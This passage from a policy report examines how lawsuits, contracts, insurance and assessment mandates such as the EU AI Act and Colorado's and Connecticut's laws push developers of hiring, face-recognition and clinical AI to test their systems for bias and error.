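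These terms go further than New York's bias audit law because they require the police to change their practices. But most of them concern what officers do with a match, not how accurate the software is. Williams sued the city, its police chief and a detective, so the settlement cost the software's supplier nothing.

Police in Detroit also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023 after false matches. A robbery victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up. Woodruff sued the detective, but a federal judge ruled for the detective in 2025. Claims like hers are hard to win because a human identification comes between the software's error and the arrest, even when that error put the innocent person in the line-up.

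### Claims over clinical AI

The best-documented lawsuit over AI in medical care is about payment rather than diagnosis. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. They alleged that the company used nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, to stop paying for nursing care too early. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

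The complaint alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of their appeals succeeded. The tool's overall error rate may be lower than 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if so few patients appealed, the insurer had little to lose from a wrong refusal.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff or doctors would make these decisions. The surviving claims depend on who made the decisions, so UnitedHealth could lose even if nH Predict is accurate. Another insurer that had promised less might avoid liability even if its tool were inaccurate.

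In a case that dealt directly with testing, the Texas attorney general accused Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, of exaggerating the software's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or to have an independent auditor check the claim. The remedy was inexpensive and led directly to better evidence, and the state did not have to prove that a patient had been hurt.

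### From harm to compensation

Before suing, a person has to know that AI was involved. Williams found out from what detectives said while questioning him. Mobley's side inferred it partly from how quickly the rejections came. HR Dive describes another suit, against the hiring software company Eightfold, which allegedly compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". Because this complaint is about secrecy, the applicants may not have to show that the rankings were biased.

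The next difficulty is finding out what the system did. Workday's customers can switch its AI features on or off, and applicants can't see which ones are on. Even with a court's help, the two sides have argued at length about who belongs in the case. According to People Matters, Workday said the case should include only people scored by one feature, Candidate Skills Match, because another product, HiredScore, was built on separate technology.

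The person then has to prove that the system caused the harm. For disparate impact, Lin's order requires a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them. Many rejections in a row don't by themselves prove discrimination, because most applications fail. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness, so about 92% of applications ended without an offer. Even without discrimination, someone with a 2% chance of an offer from each application would get no offers from 100 applications about 13% of the time.

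In a related argument, Workday says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed AI feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the individual stories. But people joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would probably look alike either way. A much better test would be whether the gap between older and younger applicants was wider at the employers that had switched the feature on.

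According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records they obtained contain no ages. Lin noted that a court in a case against Google had suggested that graduation dates might serve instead. A developer that doesn't record applicants' ages can't easily test for age bias, but it is also harder to sue. Unless courts treat a failure to test as evidence of carelessness, the threat of a lawsuit may therefore discourage some firms from finding out whether their systems are biased.

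One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, lost a disability claim in March because the complaint did not explain how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. The amended complaint alleges that the tools detected gaps in employment and medical leave. An outsider has to allege something like this to get a chance to see the system, but can hardly know it before then.

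The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five people harmed by a hiring tool learns that software was involved, one in 20 of those sues, and one in four of those who sue wins full compensation. The firm then pays for 0.25% of the harm. In the earlier example, a developer that pays for such a small share of the harm spends $100,000 on safety when it should spend $2 million, and total cost is ten times the minimum. A class action can greatly increase this share, because one person who learns about the software and sues can recover compensation for everyone else.

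### What court records leave out

Court records are a poor guide to how often AI does harm or how often firms pay for it. People who never learn that software was involved leave no court record, and neither do employers that settle privately after a letter from a lawyer. The Williams settlement is public, but companies that settle often insist on secrecy. Paying a secret settlement may still persuade a company to test more.

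A small number of lawsuits could therefore mean that the tools do little harm, that victims can't sue, or that fear of being sued has already made firms careful. Surveys offer a little evidence for the last explanation, since practitioners say that legal risk helps them win support for their work. Liability probably has some effect before anyone files a claim, but it is much harder to say whether that effect is close to large enough.

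### Contracts that move the risk

When a claim succeeds, someone other than the developer may have to pay. Paul Lopez, an employment lawyer quoted in Tripp Scott's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*, says liability will ultimately fall on the employer, although the employer might argue that the software was defective and seek money from the vendor. Whether the employer recovers anything probably depends on their contract, which the vendor often writes.

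The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money, and are worse placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that it recommended due diligence duties for every company in the supply chain, scaled to its role and the seriousness of the risk, and an obligation to say when AI is in use.

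The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, is more satisfied with existing law. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, it thinks the courts can already resolve most disputes over AI, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks contracts will probably be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence law filling the gaps. The taskforce's statements are not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones.

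The two bodies disagree less than they seem to, because they considered different questions. The taskforce considered how a court would decide a dispute once the parties were before it, and the committee considered whether injured people can get to court at all. The taskforce's answer also supports the committee's complaint. If contracts determine who pays, the stronger company can usually make the other one pay, and a rejected applicant has no say in the terms.

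Colorado has tried to limit how far AI companies can shift liability to each other. Its new AI law, SB26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. When someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over a decision that an automated tool materially influenced, the court will divide liability between the tool's developer and deployer according to fault. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* explains that the law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's own misconduct or shift liability for discrimination.

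Suppose an applicant wins $1 million and the court puts 70% of the fault on the developer. If the employer had agreed in its contract to cover all such claims, it would previously have paid the whole sum. The new law voids that term, so the developer owes $700,000.

Colorado's rule should make developers more careful, though perhaps by less than it appears. In Tsoy's model, the developer would raise its fee to offset the rule and safety would not change, but the model assumes that deployers can tell how safe the product is. Many small employers can't, so they probably accept risky terms without demanding a lower price. The rule should do the most good in those cases.

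The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, so an applicant still has to get through every earlier step, although new notices should help with the first one. Developers are generally not liable when a deployer uses the tool outside its documented purpose, which gives them a reason to describe that purpose narrowly. Most health care organisations and FDA-regulated devices are largely exempt, so the law will do little for a patient whose scan the software misread.

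### How an insurer could require assurance

AI Frontiers points out that an insurer that covers AI losses has its own money at stake. According to Trout, insurers can influence the companies they cover by charging riskier customers more, making customers bear the first part of any loss, monitoring them, requiring certain safety practices and refusing to pay if a customer broke the terms. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation.

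An insurer covering a résumé-ranking tool might ask for bias tests on each type of job before quoting a price. It could exclude untested jobs from coverage, offer a discount for repeating the tests every year, and reject a claim if the supplier had lied about the results.

Insurance can also increase harm, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's demands more than offset moral hazard.

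The earlier example of a developer with too little money to pay for an accident shows how this works. The developer owns $10 million, and spending x million dollars on safety gives it a 0.1/x chance of causing $40 million of harm. In the table, the insurer charges only what it expects to pay out, adding nothing for its costs or profit. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Safety spending | Premium | Developer's expected payments to victims | Total cost to developer | Total cost to everyone |
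|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Full cover, price depends on safety work | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Developer pays first $10 million, price is fixed | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

An insurer that provides full cover and can check the safety work will charge a developer $4 million if the developer spends $1 million on safety, and $2 million if it spends $2 million. The developer will spend the additional $1 million because doing so reduces its premium by $2 million.

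In the last row, the insurer can't tell how careful the developer is, so it charges every developer the same price. Victims now receive full compensation, but the product is no safer than it was without insurance. An insurer of hiring tools could easily have this problem if it relied on a questionnaire. To tell which developers are careful, it would need something like the independent tests of the sepsis model or pymetrics.

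The table also illustrates the case for compulsory cover. Buying the better policy doubles the developer's own costs from $2 million to $4 million, because the developer now pays for harm that victims would otherwise have borne. A developer in this position will not buy the policy unless a law or a customer requires it to.

### When Trout expects insurance to work

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, collects examples of insurers reducing harm and of insurers failing to do so. Some have enforced safety codes, audited their customers' risk management and spread better practices. Others have underpriced policies to win business, failed to coordinate, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information that might be used against them. Whether a policy reduces harm depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how much insurers compete.

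Trout expects insurance to add little for small risks, or for products that hurt their own buyers, because customers already punish bad sellers. Insurance should help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, partly because managers tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. A firm may also expect the government to rescue it after a very large loss, which gives it even less reason to be careful.

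For the most advanced AI developers, Trout recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. Such an insurer has no rival to undercut its prices, and each owner has a reason to worry about the others' safety. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would then be assessing itself. Trout considers a broad requirement with low coverage limits and few conditions much worse. Trout also argues that insurance works better where the law makes one party pay regardless of fault, because this removes much of the argument over who was careless.

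Hiring tools fit this pattern only partly. The harm falls on outsiders, which favours insurance, but it consists of many small losses caused by suppliers of every size. A jointly owned insurer could monitor five large laboratories much more easily than hundreds of software companies.

The bigger problem is that insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, not on the total harm. If a tool does $4 million of harm and victims recover 0.25% of it, the expected claims come to $10,000, and no insurer will demand a $20,000 test to prevent them. Compulsory insurance can cover claims that a developer can't afford to pay, but it can't help when victims don't sue. Delay also makes premiums harder to set. An insurer that covered Workday in 2023 would still not know whether it faced one claim or millions.

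Face recognition has a similar difficulty, because a city large enough to pay its own settlements may not insure against them, leaving no insurer to impose conditions. Liability and insurance look more promising for diagnostic AI, since hospitals and doctors already carry malpractice insurance and patients have an established way to claim. A malpractice insurer could reasonably ask whether a hospital had tested its sepsis alert on its own patients, and the test would cost little compared with one serious claim.

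### Exclusions and new policies

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general liability policies for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors, which would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. These exclusions suggest that some insurers don't think they can price the risk. It is unclear how many policies now contain them.

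Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when a system performs worse than expected. Both assess a system before they cover it, so a supplier needs test results to get a policy. But the suppliers that volunteer for assessment are probably those with good results. A policy that pays when accuracy falls also may not cover discrimination by a tool that still works as it did when the insurer tested it.

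Verisk's exclusions may not affect many hiring claims. They apply to generative AI, which would leave out a tool that only scores applicants, and US employers usually insure against discrimination claims under a separate type of policy. Where an exclusion does apply, the firm bears the risk itself. That gives a firm with enough money to pay claims more reason to test its system, but people harmed by a firm that cannot pay may go uncompensated.

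## What happened to laws requiring assessments in the EU and the United States

New York's bias audit law covers one use of AI in one city. The EU's AI Act and a Colorado law, both passed in 2024, were much broader, requiring companies to assess AI used for jobs, health care, credit and public services. Neither set of requirements has taken effect. The EU postponed its rules in July 2026, six days before many of them were due to start, and Colorado repealed its law. There is therefore a good deal of evidence about what broad mandates require and cost, and how well they survive politically, but almost none about whether they prevent harm.

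### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, law enforcement and biometrics. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do.

The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, give customers instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. The developer must also have a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) and monitor the product after sale. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must assess in writing how the system could affect people's rights.

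A developer can decide that a system on the EU's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Cooley (2026) reports that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, tried to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council of national governments kept a simpler version. In New York, an employer that exempts itself leaves no public record. The EU register should at least give inspectors a list of exemptions to check.

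### Who checks the systems

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the developer assesses its own system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. People often wrongly describe the Act as requiring third-party audits of all high-risk AI.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Résumé-ranking tool | Developer |
| Police software that does not use biometrics | Developer |
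| Police face recognition, if the developer fully applied EU standards | Developer, or a public authority if the developer prefers |
| Police face recognition, if it did not or if no standards exist | A public authority |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment under device law | An approved outside body |

In a self-assessment, the developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documents to decide whether the product complies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Authorities can ask for the documents later, but nobody else has to repeat the tests before the product goes on sale. Self-assessment can miss problems, as it did when pymetrics analysed its own results and overlooked differences within individual jobs.

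Under the EU's rules for face recognition, an outside authority must assess the product until technical standards are finished. After that, a developer that follows the standards can assess its own product. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside checking of a technology for which independent tests have been especially useful.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors and how well self-assessment works, which it can hardly judge until developers have completed some self-assessments.

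### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for hiring, policing and the other listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The main official reason was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn vague duties, such as making a system accurate, into specific tests, and the law presumes that a developer that passes them has complied. Many countries were also late in appointing the authorities that will enforce the Act, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Competitiveness was another motive. The Council's announcement, carried in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the change as a step towards "a more competitive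 European Union".

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they keep companies from benefiting if work on the standards is slow. But the duties could again start before the standards are ready.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) conceded that postponement could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It called the delay proportionate because the alternative might be unworkable or extremely expensive. It forecast savings of at least €5 billion by 2029, but this total covers a package of changes to digital law, including rules on data and cookies.

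The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that 127 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to abandon the package. The campaign group Finance Watch warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model could have no remedy and might never learn how the lender decided. The warning about remedies is probably too strong, because data protection and discrimination laws still apply, though they mostly help people who already suspect something went wrong.

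### Products that escape the new duties

Under the amended Act, a product on sale before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling copies of it. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the 16-month delay extends it to hiring tools launched during that time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

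The exemption gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major changes afterwards. If a developer discovers that an exempt hiring tool is biased, a minor adjustment might keep the exemption, while a thorough redesign would make the tool subject to all the duties. The rule could therefore discourage the thorough corrections that assurance should produce.

Another change in the same regulation makes testing easier but doesn't require anyone to test. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, and the amended Act lets deployers as well as developers use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An employer could then check its own results by ethnic group. Many of pymetrics' clients couldn't do this because data was missing.

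### What compliance might cost

The main estimates are all based on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the Commission in 2021. It considers a product that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost per product (€) |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2,763 |
| Records and documents | 4,390 |
| Information for users | 3,627 |
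| Human oversight | 7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 10,733 |
| Total | 29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost if the developer does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues reduce their estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to roughly €18,700, to account for learning and for work that developers already do.

The quality management system costs much more. For a company with 100 employees and no such system, the study puts the cost of setting one up and getting one product through an outside assessment at €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. A company that only has to upgrade its system would pay €117,750 to €174,800, plus the same annual amount. (The study's summary table has the headings for these two kinds of company the wrong way round.)

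The evidence behind these figures is thin. One expert at Philips supplied most of the numbers for quality management from his experience with medical devices. Six of the 11 people who responded at a workshop considered them the most realistic. Most experts there thought the study's labour cost of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The estimates exclude outside legal advice and the cost of delaying a product's launch, and they predate the final Act.

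### A small developer and a large one

Suppose two companies sell hiring tools. The small one has 50 employees, one tool and no quality management system. The large one has 1,000 employees, ten tools, and quality and security systems that only need updating. Both assess their own tools, so the table leaves out the fees the study gives for outside auditors.

| First-year cost (€) | Small developer | Large developer |
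|---|---|---|
| The five requirements | 29,000 | 293,000 |
| Quality and security systems | 86,000–146,000 | 58,000 |
| One employee to oversee quality | 62,000 | 62,000 |
| Documents for each tool | 8,000–23,000 | 100,000–300,000 |
| Total | 185,000–260,000 | 513,000–713,000 |
| Total per tool | 185,000–260,000 | 51,000–71,000 |

The small developer pays more than three times as much per tool as the large one. If each company earns €100,000 per employee, the cost is 3.7% to 5.2% of the small company's revenue and 0.5% to 0.7% of the large one's. If the five requirements cost the same every year, the small developer would pay about €92,000 a year in later years, two-thirds of it for the employee who oversees quality.

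These figures are rough. The study's formula covers companies with up to 100 employees, but the estimate for the large developer applies it to a much larger company. Some documents may also count towards two requirements, which would make the totals too high. The 2026 amendment should lower the small developer's costs by letting all small and medium-sized firms, not just the smallest, use a simplified quality system.

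Whether €185,000 is too much depends partly on how many people the tool affects. Compliance costs €1.85 per applicant if the small developer's tool ranks 100,000 applicants in its first year, and €185 if it ranks 1,000. The EU bases its relief on a company's size, which is a poor guide to how much harm its product could do, because a 50-person company's tool can reject as many applicants as a 1,000-person company's.

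### The dispute over €31 billion and €400,000

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this figure seemed to come from applying the full 17% to all spending on AI. The study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and that companies already did some of the work.

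On those assumptions, the study's annual figures for the EU add up to about €2.4 billion for 2021 to 2025, or €4.4 billion with outside assessments. The 10% is a guess, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. Even 15% would raise the cost only by half, leaving it far below €31 billion.

The think tank also wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that the original numbers were different and that the think tank had probably just added the set-up and annual costs. But the study itself adds them and gives a first-year maximum of €401,450, for a company with 100 employees, no quality management system and outside auditors to pay. An EU official quoted by Tech Monitor made a similar point about company size. The study's maximum for a company with 50 employees is about €319,000, and the developer of a hiring tool would not have to pay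 outside auditors.

Commission staff considered it misleading for the think tank's paper to include the cost of a quality management system, because most companies that make AI already have one. Ben Mueller, who wrote the paper, defended the inclusion in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). An established supplier of medical software probably has such a system, but a start-up with its first hiring tool may not, and setting one up would then be its largest cost.

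Politicians and industry have used the high figures since. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, applied the €400,000 cost to a company with €10 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin, and concluded that its profits would fall by 40%. With the small developer's costs from the table, the same company would lose 18% to 26% of its profit in the first year and about 9% a year after that. This is still a serious burden unless the company can raise its prices. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, used the larger figure in its headline more than four years after CEPS corrected it.

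There are few independent checks of the Commission's study. Intellera (2022) warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple smaller companies, but it based its estimate on that study. The trade association KI Bundesverband (2026) quotes a mid-sized company that spent heavily on staff and consultants "without any of this generating real value for the product". This is at least evidence of actual spending, though the association chose which company to quote. It doesn't show whether the work benefited the people on whom customers use the product.

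### Colorado's repealed law

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. The law covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about jobs, health care, housing, loans and similar matters. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB26-189, which drops most of the duties to look for problems in advance.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
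|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to avoid discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Run a risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Write an impact assessment | Deployers, every year | None |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Give deployers documents on uses and risks | Developers | Developers |
| Tell people about the tool | Deployers | Deployers |
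| Let people challenge a bad outcome | Yes | Correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

Under the new law, a rejected applicant should receive an explanation within 30 days that covers the tool's part in the decision. If she gets a human review, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the software. Applicants could learn much more than most do now, but they could not tell from a single explanation that a tool rejects older applicants more often.

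Lawyers disagree about how far the law's scope has shrunk. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it significantly narrower. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the law now covers a tool if it is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which is probably a lower threshold than before. It is also lower than New York's, where an employer can avoid the audit duty by giving an interview more weight than the tool.

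Goodwin also expects the new law's liability rules to encourage some companies to keep testing, so that they can show they took care. That is plausible for a large employer with a legal department, but a company that doubts anyone will sue has little reason to keep testing.

#### Who wanted the change

Businesses complained that Colorado's 2024 law was complex and burdensome. Governor Jared Polis shared that concern when he signed it, and he later set up the working group that proposed the replacement. He also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC criticised the removal of safety and testing duties.

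In its April 2026 lawsuit, xAI argued that parts of Colorado's 2024 law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department asked to join the case. The state's attorney general then agreed to hold off on enforcing the law, and the court accepted the arrangement without ruling on whether the law was valid.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law passed by an overwhelming majority, with support from Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he calls the earlier version "pretty aggressive" and says he may have been a little ahead of his time.

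Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so nobody knows whether its annual impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or cost as much as businesses feared. The repeal is evidence of strong opposition, but legislators based it on predictions of the law's effects.

### Connecticut's voluntary bias testing

Connecticut chose a milder approach in a law that its governor signed on 2 June 2026. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and employees when AI materially influences a decision about them, what the tool is for and what kinds of data it uses. Djuric (2026), in *Connecticut*, explains that an employer cannot escape liability for discrimination by blaming the software, even if another company supplied it. Courts and regulators may consider evidence of bias testing, but the law does not require any. (The state's pilot scheme for verifying AI models is separate.)

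The value of this incentive depends on the chance of a successful claim. Suppose a bias test costs $20,000 and a lost case costs $365,000, the amount the tutoring company paid to settle its age discrimination case. If evidence of testing halves the employer's chance of losing, the test pays for itself only if the chance without testing was above 11%. If 20 employers share the cost of the test, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. The rule could therefore encourage cheap, shared tests, but probably not a thorough examination of one employer's own results.

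Fear of a lawsuit can still discourage employers from testing, because if a test finds bias and the employer does nothing about the bias, the result could help an applicant who sues. If testing were compulsory, employers could not choose to skip it.

### Federal pressure on state laws

The Trump administration regards state regulation of AI as a threat to American innovation and wants to limit it. The president has issued an executive order to do so, and the Justice Department's move against Colorado fits the same policy. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. According to EPIC, 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

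Goodwin reported in 2026 that the administration's efforts had not slowed state lawmaking on AI. But those efforts may affect what the laws contain. Colorado removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, before any court had ruled on them. Connecticut's employment rules and California's SB 813 both leave the testing or audit voluntary, though local opposition to compulsory audits could also explain that.

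Uncertainty about whether a law will survive can also reduce assurance before anyone repeals it. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that a court or legislature will remove a duty, it has good reason to wait before hiring staff to comply.

### The burden on small firms and the rewards of delay

The claim that mandates burden small companies is credible, because much of the cost is fixed and a large developer can spread it over many products. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid making high-risk AI. The researchers still expected only a moderate effect on the survival of small firms, partly because many would buy certified tools instead of building their own.

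The claim that mandates delay useful tools is stronger for diagnosis than for hiring. A developer that assesses its own hiring tool does not have to wait for anyone. The developer of a medical device may have to wait for an approved body to assess it, and in 2021 the study found that bodies qualified to assess AI were in extremely short supply. If the device would help doctors find more cancers, the wait harms patients too.

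The delay also disadvantages companies that prepared for the original deadline. A small developer that hired someone to oversee quality in time for August 2026 will have paid that employee about €83,000 by December 2027. A rival that did nothing will have saved that money, and it can keep selling its tool without complying if it launches before the new date. The first developer's spending may have improved its product, but many buyers cannot see the difference. No survey shows how many companies were ready, so the extent of this unfairness is unknown.

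Late standards were a good reason to postpone formal certification, because a developer that guessed at the requirements might have had to do the work twice. They were a weaker reason to postpone everything, since a developer does not need a European standard to compare how often its hiring tool selects men and women, or to record how accurate it is on a customer's data. The EU could have required those basic tests from August 2026 and left the full assessment until later. Some companies would then have had to repeat tests once the standards appeared, but repeating them would probably have been cheap for hiring tools. Small developers would also have had 16 more months to set up the quality management system, which is the most expensive part.
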